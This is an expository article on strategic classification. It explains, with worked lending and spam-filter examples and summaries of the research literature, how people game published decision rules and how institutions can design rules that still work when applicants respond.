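# Strategic classification: how people respond to published decision rules, and what can still be guaranteed

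## Why a published decision rule changes the people it judges

Strategic classification is the study of fixed rules for judging people who can learn the rule and change the attributes it uses. Banks, employers, universities and welfare offices all use such rules. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, gives the examples of people who open extra credit accounts to raise their credit score before applying for a loan, and students who switch schools to get a better class rank. The field is named after *Strategic Classification* by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), which most later work cites as 2016, the date of its conference version. The field takes its methods for building rules from machine learning and its account of how people respond from economics.

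The institution is the party that sets the rule, also called the learner, principal or decision-maker in papers. An applicant is a person the rule judges, also called an agent.

### A lender with a threshold

A lender wants to predict whether a loan applicant will repay. It has a file on each applicant that lists income, existing debts, number of credit cards, and credit score. Each of these attributes is a feature, and the outcome the lender wants to predict, repaid or not repaid, is the label. A decision rule, which machine learning calls a classifier, is a fixed function that turns features into a decision. One of the simplest useful rules uses only the credit score and approves everyone at or above some threshold.

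To choose the threshold, the lender goes back to old loans for which it knows both the score and the outcome. These are the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, with these (invented) figures:

| Credit score | Borrowers | Repaid |
|---|---|---|
| below 600 | 300 | 90 (30%) |
| 600–649 | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| 650–699 | 200 | 140 (70%) |
| 700 and above | 300 | 270 (90%) |

A threshold of 650 approves 500 people, of whom 90 default. It refuses the other 500, of whom 170 would have repaid. That makes 260 mistakes, an error of 26%. Moving the threshold to 600 gives 300 mistakes and moving it to 700 gives 340, so the lender settles on 650. (A real lender would not count a default and a lost good customer as equally bad, but nothing below depends on that.)

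The error on the training data makes the rule look more accurate than it is, because the lender picked the threshold to fit those same loans. The usual remedy is to set some old loans aside, choose the rule without looking at them, and then measure the share of them it gets wrong, which is called the test error.

### What a test error promises

Test error matters because it comes with a guarantee. Write $D$ for the population the loans come from, meaning how often each combination of features $x$ and label $y$ turns up in it. The true error of a rule $f$ on that population is

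$$\mathrm{err}_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x) \neq y].$$

If the lender sets aside $n$ loans, each drawn independently from $D$, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that the test error differs from the true error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 10,000 loans, the chance that the two differ by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. The bound holds for any population and any rule that the lender fixed beforehand.

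The inequality only covers applicants drawn from $D$, though, so to apply the number to next year's applicants, the lender has to assume that they also come from $D$. Nearly every guarantee in machine learning depends on this same-distribution assumption, and for many problems it is harmless. Training a cat detector doesn't change photographs of cats, for example, but loan applicants might change their behavior in response to a published lending rule.

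### After the threshold becomes public

Suppose the lender announces that it will lend to anyone with a score of at least 650. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming any more able to repay, for example by opening another account or shuffling balances between cards, and the loan is worth enough to them to justify a rise of up to 50 points but no more. Everyone with a score between 600 and 649 will then apply with exactly 650. Applicants already at 650 or above have no reason to change anything, and for those below 600 the loan isn't worth the effort.

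The published threshold of 650 now works in effect as a threshold of 600, so the lender approves 700 people instead of 500, and 210 of them default instead of 90. It still refuses 90 people who would have repaid. The error rate has risen from 26% to 30%. The score has also changed in meaning. In the 650–699 band, 70% of people used to repay, and now 55% do.

Of the 200 people who raised their scores, 80 were sound borrowers whom the rule would have wrongly refused, so accepting them helped the lender. The other 120 were people the lender should have refused but now accepts. The lender is worse off overall here because the people just below a well-chosen threshold are, on average, people it was right to refuse.

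The original distribution, $D$, is the population before the lender deploys the rule. The induced distribution, $D_f$, is the population after people have responded to a particular rule $f$. The lender's two error rates, $\mathrm{err}_D(f)$ and $\mathrm{err}_{D_f}(f)$, are both correct, and more testing doesn't close the gap between them. If the lender tested the rule on a million old loans, the error would still be about 26%, because they all date from before the announcement.

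Populations change for other reasons too. A recession makes borrowers at every score less likely to repay, and machine learning has long had methods for that kind of drift. But a recession does not depend on the lender's threshold. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that drift methods let the population change over time but not in response to the classifier. With a threshold of 650, the people who move are those between 600 and 649. With a threshold of 700, they would be those between 650 and 699. *Strategic ML* (Rosenfeld, 2024), a conference tutorial, describes the general pattern as a band of people just short of the boundary who all move onto it, with the choice of rule determining where the band lies. The lender therefore cannot sample a single "after" population before choosing a rule, because each candidate rule produces a different one.

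The lender might keep the rule secret to prevent gaming, which is a common reason for secrecy, especially in credit scoring. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long. Information about the rule can leak, and outsiders can often infer much of it from who gets approved. Regulators also sometimes require institutions to disclose how they decide. One aim of Hardt and colleagues' paper was to find out when a public rule can do about as well as a secret one, and they allow that in some cases it may not.

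Gaming means changing features without changing the label, as when an applicant opens another credit card to raise a credit score but is no more likely to repay. Improvement means changing features in a way that also improves the label, as when a student studies more for an admissions test and becomes a stronger student.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists and evaluators had noticed the general pattern well before anyone described it for classifiers. In the early 1970s central banks began steering by monetary targets, each tending to choose the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. That year, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity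 "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The better-known version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law, based on the evaluation of social programmes, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which went to a conference in Hungary in 1974. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think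 Campbell's law arguably has precedence over Goodhart's. The clearest illustration in Campbell (2011, a reprint of the 1976 text) is a schooling experiment in Texarkana, where contractors who were paid for raising pupils' test scores taught them the answers to questions that would be on the final test.

Both laws warn of a tendency without giving its size. Taken literally, Goodhart's law implies that the lender's score would become useless on the day of the announcement. In the example above, it got worse by four percentage points, because applicants could afford a 50-point rise but not a 100-point rise. If any rise had been free, every applicant would have shown up with at least 650, and the lender would have learned nothing from the score. The damage therefore depends on the manipulation cost, which is the cost to an applicant of moving from their true features to others. Campbell thought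 some indicators, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune to distortion, and he wanted people to study why. Strategic classification studies a narrower version of that question, for decisions about individuals, and models the manipulation cost mathematically.

Goodhart pointed to a second way targets can go wrong. The authority that sets a target also wants to be seen to meet it, so it may adjust its own conduct or ignore it when the people it regulates manipulate the outcome. The newer field mostly leaves this problem aside, and in its standard models, the institution wants only to be accurate.

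### From spam filters to loan applicants

The mathematical study of this problem began with spam filters. Early filters worked well until spammers began adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up telltale ones with stray punctuation. Whenever engineers updated the filters to catch one trick, spammers found another. Dalvi and colleagues modeled this as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Adversary disguises a message only when the gain from getting it through exceeds the cost of changing it. For example, a spammer will not alter an email so much that it stops selling the product. Classifier works out the lowest-cost disguise for each message and builds a filter that accounts for it. In their spam experiments, this filter could greatly outperform one trained in the ordinary way. The result assumes that each player knows all of the other's costs and payoffs, which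 Dalvi and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice.

Dalvi and colleagues had Adversary respond to a naive filter and the filter respond in turn. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, instead used a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. The email provider commits to a filter, and the senders, who can probe it by experiment, adapt. The provider should therefore choose the filter that does best after the senders have adapted. Much of the earlier work had assumed a zero-sum game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. Brückner and Scheffer thought this too pessimistic even for criminals, because a fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, not to make the provider's filter perform badly. A provider that assumes senders want to do maximum damage may end up with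 a worse filter than necessary.

Hardt and colleagues kept the order of play and replaced the spammer with an ordinary person. Their opening example is school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so an admissions office could in principle use it, and parents could respond by buying books that nobody reads. Most of the field's standard assumptions come from their formal version of this game. For an experiment on real data, they returned to spam, using reviews on a Brazilian social network.

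The switch from spammers to applicants is more than a change of example. An attacker wants the system to get it wrong. An applicant wants a loan, and is just as happy to get it because the lender judged correctly. When a sound borrower gets approved both sides gain, and Hardt and colleagues give this as their reason for setting the zero-sum models aside. It affects behaviour too. In the usual models of adversarial attack, Rosenfeld notes, the attacker has a budget and spends all of it on every input, while a strategic applicant moves only if there is something to gain and then only as far as the boundary. A lender that took every applicant for an attacker would be guarding against a great many people who were never going to do anything, and would probably turn away good borrowers in the process. (Lenders do meet real attackers, such as card fraudsters, and for them the older models fit better.)

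Attackers and applicants both make a rule's old test error out of date. The lender's rule in the example is wrong for 26% of the people who borrowed before anyone knew the threshold, but for 30% of those who will apply once it is published. If the lender responds by changing the threshold, neither figure applies, because a different band of people will find it worthwhile to move. Any guarantee about a published rule, whether of accuracy or of a limit on errors, must therefore specify the population it holds for.

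## The Stackelberg model of an institution and its applicants

In the credit-score example, applicants would raise their scores by up to 50 points to get a loan. The standard model of strategic classification derives such a limit from the value of approval to the applicant and the cost of changing the score. A lender who knows both can predict how applicants would respond to each possible threshold and publish the one that gives the best results after they respond.

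### The order of play

The model is a Stackelberg game in which the institution moves first. It runs as follows:

1. An applicant has true features $x$ and a label $y$, and the pair comes from the original distribution $D$. The institution has a sample of such pairs from the past, but it never sees the true $x$ of a new applicant.
2. The institution publishes a rule $f$, where $f(x)=1$ means approve and $f(x)=0$ means refuse.
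3. The applicant reads the rule and presents features $x'$, which may or may not equal $x$. Getting from $x$ to $x'$ costs $c(x,x')$, and staying put is free.
4. The institution applies $f$ to $x'$. The label is still $y$, so a borrower who would have defaulted before the change will default after it.

Approval is worth 1 to the applicant, who therefore picks the features that maximise approval minus cost. This is the best response:

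$$\Delta_f(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \; \big[\, f(x') - c(x,x') \,\big].$$

An applicant whom the rule already approves stays put. Anyone else finds the cheapest profile that the rule approves and moves there if the cost is below 1. If the cost is 1 or more, moving isn't worth it. (By convention an applicant who is indifferent doesn't move.)

The institution wants its decision on the presented features to match the label, so it solves

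$$\min_f \; \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\, f(\Delta_f(x)) \neq y \,\big].$$

This quantity is $\mathrm{err}_{D_f}(f)$, the error on the induced distribution. Ordinary training uses the same formula with $x$ in place of $\Delta_f(x)$. Here the rule appears twice, because it determines both who gets approved and what features people have when they apply. The distribution map is the function that assigns to each rule its induced distribution. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, points out that the best response supplies this map here.

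Many papers write the two decisions as +1 and −1, which makes approval worth 2 instead of 1. Nothing else changes.

### Thresholds of 60 and 80

Suppose the lender's score runs from 0 to 100, with applicants spread evenly along it, and exactly those at 60 or above would repay. Each added point costs an applicant 0.05, so a 20-point rise costs as much as the loan is worth, and nobody raises their score by more than that.

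If applicants didn't react, the lender would make no mistakes with a threshold of 60. Once the lender publishes that threshold, everyone between 40 and 60 raises their score to 60, gets a loan and defaults, so the lender misjudges 20% of applicants. If the lender publishes 80 instead, people between 60 and 80 raise their scores to 80, while people below 60 find that reaching 80 is not worth the effort. The lender then approves exactly those who would repay.

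| Published threshold | Approved, by true score | Wrong decisions | Sound borrowers who must pay to get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 and above | 20% | none |
| 70 | 50 and above | 10% | those at 60–70, at an average cost of 0.25 |
| 80 | 60 and above | 0% | those at 60–80, at an average cost of 0.50 |
| 90 | 70 and above | 10% | those at 70–90, at an average cost of 0.50 |

The threshold of 80 is a strategy-robust rule, meaning the lender chose it for the behaviour it expects after deployment instead of the behaviour it observed before. Applicants spend the same total on gaming under 60 and under 80, because in both cases a fifth of them climb, by 10 points on average, at a cost of 0.5 each. Under 60 the climbers are people who will default, whereas under 80 they are sound borrowers who would have been approved without climbing if nobody gamed. The lender's objective leaves out the cost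 of climbing, so a lender who follows the model picks 80. A lender who also cared about sound borrowers' costs might choose 70.

This holds even when scores don't cleanly separate good borrowers from bad ones. In the credit-score example, publishing the threshold of 650 raised the error rate from 26% to 30%. Publishing 700 instead would bring it back to 26%, because people between 650 and 699 would raise their scores to 700 and nobody below 650 would. Moving the threshold cancels the effect of gaming, but it can't make the score predict repayment better than it originally did.

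### Why a threshold is enough when costs are separable

With a single score, the lender only has to choose a number. Real files have many features, and a rule could carve them up in any way at all. Hardt and colleagues found a broad class of costs for which the choice still comes down to one number. They call a cost function separable when each profile has its own price and an applicant pays only the difference between two prices:

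$$c(x,x') = \max\{0,\; g(x') - g(x)\}.$$

In their school-admissions example, a household that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for the extra 50, and one that goes from 100 to 50 pays nothing. The lender's example has the same form, with $g(x) = 0.05x$. Their full definition allows different price functions for the starting profile and the destination, provided everyone has a free option.

For any rule, let $s$ be the lowest price among the profiles it approves. An applicant who is not already approved can do no better than to move to a profile with that price, and will do so if $s - g(x) < 1$. The people who end up approved are therefore exactly those with $g(x) > s - 1$. A rule that approves every profile priced at $s$ or more approves the same people. For example, if the lender approved only scores from 62 to 64 and scores above 90, an applicant at 43 would raise their score to 62 and one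 at 70 would lower theirs to 64 for free, so the rule would approve the same people as a threshold of 62.

The institution loses a good deal in this reduction. If the cost of a profile is a weighted sum of its features, the best rule uses those same weights regardless of how well each feature predicts the label, and the data determine only the cut-off. This is because the formula implicitly makes the strong assumption that an applicant can exchange one attribute for another of equal cost for free.

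### The learning algorithm

The algorithm of Hardt and colleagues uses a sample of old cases to search for the best threshold. If the lender has six old loans, with scores of 35, 48, 57, 63, 74 and 90, and only the last three borrowers repaid, the algorithm adds 20 points to each score to get the highest threshold that borrower could still reach. This gives candidate thresholds of 55, 68, 77, 83, 94 and 110. For each candidate, it counts the mistakes the lender would make on the six loans if everyone within 20 points of the threshold were admitted. A threshold of 77 would admit the borrower at 57, who defaulted. A threshold of 83 would admit only the three who repaid, so the algorithm chooses 83. The ideal threshold is 80, and 83 wrongly refuses the 3% of applicants with scores between 60 and 63. A larger sample would bring the chosen threshold closer to 80.

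Hardt and colleagues prove that, given enough examples, the algorithm will with high probability come arbitrarily close to the best accuracy any published rule could achieve when applicants respond to it. This holds for any pattern connecting features to labels, even one that ordinary learning algorithms can't find in a reasonable time, because the algorithm has only one number left to find.

The guarantee compares the rule with the best possible rule under gaming, which may itself perform poorly. If applicants could raise their scores without effort or expense, the lender could do no better than refuse everyone and get 40% of decisions wrong, and an algorithm that found this rule would fully meet the guarantee.

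### The spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the algorithm on 7,076 user tips from Apontador, the Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They kept the 15 most informative of 60 features and gave each a cost coefficient, meant to reflect the business a spammer loses by changing it. Removing web addresses or phone numbers, or gaining followers, costs 1 per standard deviation of change, while writing more words costs 0.1. They describe these values as rather arbitrary. For comparison they used a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. They trained it without accounting for gaming.

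The experimenters simulated the spammers' behavior by computing how each tip would change if its writer played the best response. To avoid favoring their algorithm, they made the true cost differ from the cost it assumed by randomly perturbing the coefficients and adding a squared-distance term, which is not separable. They report that the algorithm beat the SVM even when spammers could change their tips only slightly and the cost estimates were quite inaccurate. A hybrid that treated the SVM's score as one of the costly attributes often did better still.

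Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, reran the set-up and got a less favorable result. A classifier that ignores strategy classified about 81% of tips correctly when there was no gaming, but only about 54% once spammers responded, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The 2016 algorithm reached about 69% when the squared-distance term in the cost function was close to zero, but quickly dropped to 50% as the term grew. Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, which trains on the same cost function that generates the responses, reached about 80% once the squared-distance term made up a fifth or more of the cost.

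The robustness to modelling errors reported in the original experiment therefore looks fragile. The comparison also favours the newer method, which was given the true cost, while the older one could not represent it. Both experiments test rules against people who follow the formula exactly, so they give no evidence on whether real spammers do.

### Costs that give no common ranking

Squared distance is not a separable cost, and the problem can be much harder without separability. Hardt and colleagues prove that for general costs, finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This holds even if the cost behaves like an ordinary distance and the institution knows everyone's label.

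The proof turns the logic puzzle 3SAT into a classification problem. The puzzle is to decide whether one can pick one term from each clause of a formula so that no two picks contradict each other. In the classification problem, each pair of clauses becomes a group of sound applicants. The institution can't approve their profiles directly, because a huge group of unsound applicants could copy them. It can only approve intermediate profiles, one for each compatible pair of picks. The sound applicants will move to these profiles, but so will the unsound applicants who represent those two picks. Admitting the sound groups is worthwhile only if the intermediate profiles keep letting in the same few unsound applicants, which happens only when all the picks are compatible and the puzzle therefore has a solution.

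With separable costs, the same approved profile is easiest for every applicant to reach, so only that profile matters. In the hard cases, different applicants can reach different profiles, and the institution has to choose which combination of profiles to approve.

The theorem concerns worst cases, and it rules out fast algorithms only when the required precision gets finer as the population grows. It leaves open whether a fast method could always get within, say, one percentage point of the best rule. Hardt and colleagues also extend their algorithm to costs that are the minimum of several separable ones, as when an applicant can choose the lowest-cost of several routes. The extended algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of routes. With 1,000 examples, it must check about a million combinations of thresholds for two routes and about $10^{15}$ for five.

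### Brückner and Scheffer's email senders

Brückner and Scheffer had faced the same difficulty in 2011 and handled it differently. In their email game, a single player represents all senders, honest and abusive. The provider's filter is a weight vector $w$ that gives each message a spam score, and the senders' cost of altering a message to lower its score is proportional to the squared distance they move it. To find its best filter, the provider has to solve an optimisation problem with another nested inside it. Such problems are NP-hard even when all the objectives and constraints are linear.

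Brückner and Scheffer avoided this difficulty by changing what senders want. An applicant in the lending game cares only about a yes or a no, but their sender suffers a loss that rises smoothly with the spam score. If features can take any value, the sender's best response shifts each message against the filter's weights, from $x_i$ to $x_i + \tau_i w$ with $\tau_i$ negative, and the nested problem reduces to one equation per message. In the simplest version, where the loss is the score itself, every message moves by the same amount if all messages matter equally to senders. This is convenient to compute, but it moves people who have no reason to move. In the lending game, an applicant at 95 does nothing because they are already above the threshold of 80.

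Brückner and Scheffer tested the filters on four collections of real email, the largest with about 170,000 messages. They trained each filter on 400 messages drawn from the oldest in a collection, then ran it on the later ones in order of date. The filters built on smooth sender losses beat an SVM and logistic regression, another standard classifier, on three of the four collections. The methods performed almost equally well on the fourth, which spans only about three months. Brückner and Scheffer attribute this to the email having had little time to change.

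Among comparisons with a significant difference, the best Stackelberg filter beat the SVM 69 times and lost 6. Against a version that assumed senders wanted to do maximum damage, it won 48 and lost 9, which supports the paper's case against zero-sum models. Against a filter from a game in which both sides move at once, it won only 16 and lost 14, so the order of play mattered much less than modeling the senders' motives correctly. This is better evidence than a simulation because the later messages came from real senders over periods of up to seven years. But those senders were adapting to the filters of the time and had never seen the ones in the test.

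The gap between the methods shrank as training data grew, and the game-based filters took much longer to train. A decade later, *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) still described the difficulty of solving the nested problem as a severe limit on real-world use.

### Training through the response

Most modern machine learning uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a rule's parameters slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. This is difficult when applicants best-respond to the rule, because their responses can jump, and there is no gradient at a jump. For example, an applicant whose true score is 60 moves to 79.9 if the threshold is 79.9, but stays at 60 if the threshold is 80.1.

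Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the yes-or-no decision in the applicant's calculation with a steep S-shaped curve, so that a small change in the rule produces a small change in the applicant's response instead of a jump. They solve the applicant's problem with software that also computes how the solution changes with the rule, and train the rule on the features as changed by applicants. They call this strategic empirical risk minimisation. It doesn't need separable costs, and it also works for some neural networks. On records of companies in financial distress, where a firm could alter only its latest figures, it beat a network that ignored gaming by roughly 15 percentage points.

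The same method can take applicants' costs into account. Levanon and Rosenfeld added a penalty for the cost that people with a positive label must incur to get a positive decision. In the lender's example, sound borrowers between 60 and 80 bear this cost. On credit-card default data, a mild penalty lowered it considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. In the lender's example, any such reduction would reduce accuracy, because only one threshold gets every decision right. With many features, several rules may be about equally accurate, and some of them impose lower costs on applicants.

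They give up guarantees for this flexibility. Podimata notes that the paper proves nothing about how close the trained rule comes to the best one, and that in the settings that motivate the field, one often cannot find a smooth loss that accounts for applicants' responses.

For rules with curved boundaries, such as most neural networks, computing the best response is still hard. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, compared two approximations. The older one assumes that applicants seek a higher score rather than approval, so under a linear rule everyone takes the same step. Some go further past the boundary than they need to, and others stop short of it when they could have crossed. The new one finds the lowest-cost point on the approved side and leaves the applicant in place if that cost exceeds the gain. On a dataset of bank customers with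 an ordinary linear classifier, the older approximation found that 3% of people could flip their decision and the new one found 24%, so a lender relying on the older one would have greatly underestimated how many people could game its rule.

Training on the better approximation helped, but not on every dataset. The full method of Geary and colleagues was the most accurate on six of nine datasets and tied for first on another, though some of these leads were well within the margin of error. On one of the other two, a simpler variant beat it by 21 points. Geary and colleagues also warn that robust rules push qualified people to game them just to avoid being wrongly refused, and that nobody has found an adequate solution.

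### Applicants who want a correct decision

In the lending game an applicant wants a yes whatever the truth. Users of a recommendation system want the system to be right about them. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, cover both by replacing $f(x')$ in the best response with a general function for the benefit the person expects, which may depend on private information $z$:

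$$\Delta_f(x,z) = \arg\max_{x'} \; \big[\, \tilde u_f(x',z) - c(x,x') \,\big].$$

In the standard game, the applicant benefits from a yes. An applicant who instead benefits from a wrong decision is an attacker, and one who benefits from a correct decision wants the same thing as the institution.

They call a problem incentive-aligned when some rule, after people respond to it, is at least as accurate as the best rule would be if nobody responded. The definition includes the institution's mistakes but not what people spend. The lender's example is aligned because a threshold of 80 with gaming is as accurate as a threshold of 60 without it, even though sound borrowers each spend 0.5 to qualify.

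Their main technical finding applies to the standard game as well. Many learning methods prefer the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example, because such boundaries tend to hold up on new data. Strategic applicants ruin this criterion. Everyone who moves lands exactly on the boundary, so the margin is zero for every rule that anyone games, and the method has no way to choose between them. The remedy is to measure distance from where people started. If $r$ is the furthest anyone will move, and labels are +1 and −1, the loss for a linear rule with weights $w$ becomes

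$$\max\{0,\; 1 - y\,(w^\top x + r\lVert w\rVert)\}.$$

In the lender's example, this means measuring how far each true score is from 60, even though the published threshold is 80. The formula contains no best response, so ordinary training software can handle it.

One experiment tested the aligned case on a dataset in which 290 people had each rated 40 coats. Simulated users adjusted their profiles so that the system's predictions matched their ratings of the coats they already knew, and the system then predicted their ratings of other coats. When users knew 24 coats, training with the strategic loss improved accuracy by 6.4% over the ordinary loss. Users and system did best when both used the same method of fitting, so this system gains by telling people how it works, whereas a lender that publishes its rule gets some harm along with any benefit.

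### What the model takes for granted

Rosenfeld lists thirteen assumptions behind the standard game. Four of them carry most of the weight in the lender's choice of 80.

The lender has to know the cost. If a point costs 0.10, nobody climbs more than 10 points, and the threshold of 80 refuses every sound borrower between 60 and 70, an error of 10%. If a point costs 0.025, people climb up to 40 points, and the threshold lets in everyone from 40 up, which is the same 20% error the lender was trying to remove. Podimata describes a more general 2024 result by Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld: a learner who commits to one assumed cost gets no useful guarantee unless the assumption is exactly right. The alternative is to pick a range of plausible costs and train for the worst of them. When Levanon and Rosenfeld tried this on artificial data, a rule trained on the wrong cost scored 74%, one trained on a range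 scored 91%, and one trained on the true cost scored nearly 100%. All of this assumes that everyone faces the same cost, which real applicants don't.

For the model to apply, applicants have to know the rule and the institution has to stick to it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a review, notes that Brückner and Scheffer assume full information, meaning that the attacker knows the filter and the provider knows the attacker's costs and options. Podimata thinks ordinary applicants are far from having full knowledge. It is also not certain who moves first. According to *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026), Zrnic and colleagues showed in 2021 that the effective order of play depends on which side adapts faster. If a lender revises its rule every week while applicants take months to change their files, the lender is in effect responding to the applicants.

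The strategy-robust rule also relies on applicants optimising exactly. A threshold of 80 works only if all the sound borrowers between 60 and 80 raise their scores. Suppose that only a share $q$ of the people who could profitably game do so. A threshold of 60 then misclassifies $20q$ percent of applicants, all of them bad borrowers who get loans, and a threshold of 80 misclassifies $20(1-q)$ percent, all of them sound borrowers who did not game and are refused. The two error rates are equal when $q = 1/2$, and any threshold between 60 and 80 has an error rate between the two. A lender who thinks that fewer than half would game should leave the threshold at 60.

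Podimata summarises a related objection from Jagadeesan and colleagues (2021), that standard algorithms are brittle when people depart from the exact best response. Jagadeesan and colleagues instead have applicants respond to a slightly blurred version of the rule. The exact best response is still the usual starting point, though, even in *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), which is about behaviourally realistic applicants.

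Finally, the model assumes that an applicant's label stays fixed when their score changes. If the easiest way to raise a score is to pay off debt, some of the people who go from the fifties to 60 will become borrowers who repay. The threshold of 60 then makes fewer mistakes than the model predicts. If the lender instead publishes a threshold of 80, the loan is out of reach for those people and gives them no reason to pay off the debt.

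## Applicants who differ in knowledge, skill and cost

With a threshold of 80, the lender made no errors because every applicant knew the threshold, raised their score exactly to it if they raised it at all, had a cost of 0.05 per point, and ignored other applicants. Dropping any one of these assumptions can change the best threshold substantially.

### Keeping the rule secret

Suppose the lender, expecting gaming, sets the threshold at 80 and keeps it secret. Applicants learn what they can from friends who have applied and from advice websites, and all conclude that the threshold is 79. Everyone between 59 and 79 climbs to 79, while people between 79 and 80 think they are safe and do nothing. The lender refuses them all. Every sound borrower between 60 and 80 loses the loan, so a one-point misjudgement raises the error rate from zero to 20%. If applicants had guessed 81 instead, those between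 61 and 80 would have climbed to 81 and got their loans, and only sound borrowers between 60 and 61 would have missed out.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the extra error the price of opacity. If $f$ is the lender's rule and $\hat f$ is the applicants' estimate of it, then

$$\mathrm{POP} = \mathrm{err}(f,\hat f) - \mathrm{err}(f,f),$$

where the first entry is the rule that decides and the second is the rule that applicants respond to. In the example the two rules disagree about only 1% of applicants, yet 20% get a different outcome. Gaming gathers people right at the boundary, which is where a small error in the estimate matters most.

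Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose outcome changes would be approved under the open rule and is refused under the secret one. Secrecy can therefore help the lender only by refusing people whom the open rule approved by mistake, and their share of applicants can't exceed the open rule's error rate. So if the share of applicants affected is more than twice that error rate, secrecy must make the lender less accurate.

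Secrecy can also help the lender. A lender that uses a threshold of 60 and ignores gaming misjudges 20% of applicants if the rule is public. If the rule is secret and everyone guesses 59, those who climb to 59 are still rejected and the lender makes no mistakes. The best secret threshold is 60 if applicants guess a point low and 79 if they guess a point high, but the lender doesn't know which they will do. Ghalme and colleagues show that a lender that did know how applicants' guesses depend on the rule could learn a good rule much as it would with a public rule.

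They tested this on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, with the site's own risk scores as labels. Each simulated applicant estimated the rule from a sample of other people's outcomes and then adjusted their application to the estimated rule. The lender used the 2016 algorithm of Hardt and colleagues. When applicants knew the rule, the algorithm did about as well as an ordinary classifier on data nobody had gamed. When they had only a few examples, its accuracy was about nine percentage points lower, and with 4,096 examples each it was still about four points lower. Few real applicants see thousands of other people's decisions, although they may have better sources than a sample of outcomes.

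Prosper also recorded who knew whom, so Ghalme and colleagues could model applicants as learning the rule from their contacts. One user would have got the loan if she had left her file unchanged. All but one of her contacts had been refused, so she misread the rule, changed her file and lost the loan. When applicants had only small samples to learn from, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the creditworthy borrowers whom the published rule would have approved. A secret rule therefore favours people with many well-informed contacts.

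### Publishing a range

A lender can also disclose part of the rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study an institution that publishes a set of possible rules and privately uses one of them. They assume that applicants are cautious and change their features only if it is worth satisfying every rule in the set. Suppose a lender announces that its threshold is between 60 and 80 and privately uses 60. Applicants would aim for 80, nobody below 60 would find that worthwhile, and the lender would approve the same people as if it had published 80. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that vagueness about a cut-off acts like a change in the manipulation cost and never beats the best accuracy available without gaming.

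Vagueness about which features count can do more. In their example, an employer announces that the coding interview will test either problem-solving or algorithmic fundamentals, but not both. Candidates who are weak in one area have to prepare for both, and those for whom this takes too much effort don't bother. The employer ends up selecting people who are good at both while testing only one. In general, a cautious applicant has to satisfy every rule the institution might use. The region where all those rules accept has corners even when each rule's boundary is a straight line, so the institution gets the effect of a more complicated rule than the one it uses.

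On artificial data with such a corner, a classifier that ignored gaming classified 62.9% of simulated applicants correctly, and a standard strategy-robust one 88.4%. Publishing two candidate rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and publishing three raised it to 99.2%. In a second artificial dataset, the cost to sound applicants fell at first as the number of candidates grew, then rose moderately. A regulator who cared about that cost would therefore allow some vagueness but limit it. On US census data, when the permitted range was very narrow, the method did no better than training an open rule and making it vague afterwards.

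This result depends heavily on the assumption that applicants play safe. If the lender announces a threshold "between 60 and 80" and uses 60, a bad borrower at 50 who takes a chance and climbs to 60 gets the loan. Under a published threshold of 80, that borrower would have stayed at 50.

### Lotteries and noisy scores

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, let the institution publish a probability of approval for each score. Applicants who raise their score then gain only the increase in that probability. In the lender's example, nobody has a reason to raise their score if the probability never rises by more than 0.05 per point. The lender could refuse everyone below 50, approve everyone above 70, and raise the probability steadily in between. This rule wrongly approves 2.5% of applicants and wrongly refuses another 2.5%.

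The lottery's 5% error is worse than the zero error of a published threshold of 80, but sound borrowers no longer spend anything. Under the threshold, they spend 0.10 per applicant, averaged over the whole population. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming, so the lottery scores 0.95 and the threshold scores 0.90. Braverman and Garg prove that for a broad class of costs, including this one, there is always a rule that achieves the highest efficiency and gives nobody a reason to move.

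A lender who cares only about accuracy would keep the threshold of 80. But raising the threshold works only if there are higher scores to require. Braverman and Garg give an example with two possible scores. Half the applicants have the low score and are unqualified, half have the high score and are qualified, and moving up costs 0.5. Any fixed rule gets half the decisions wrong, because the lender can't require anything above the high score. Approving high scorers always and low scorers half the time removes the gain from moving and gets 75% of decisions right.

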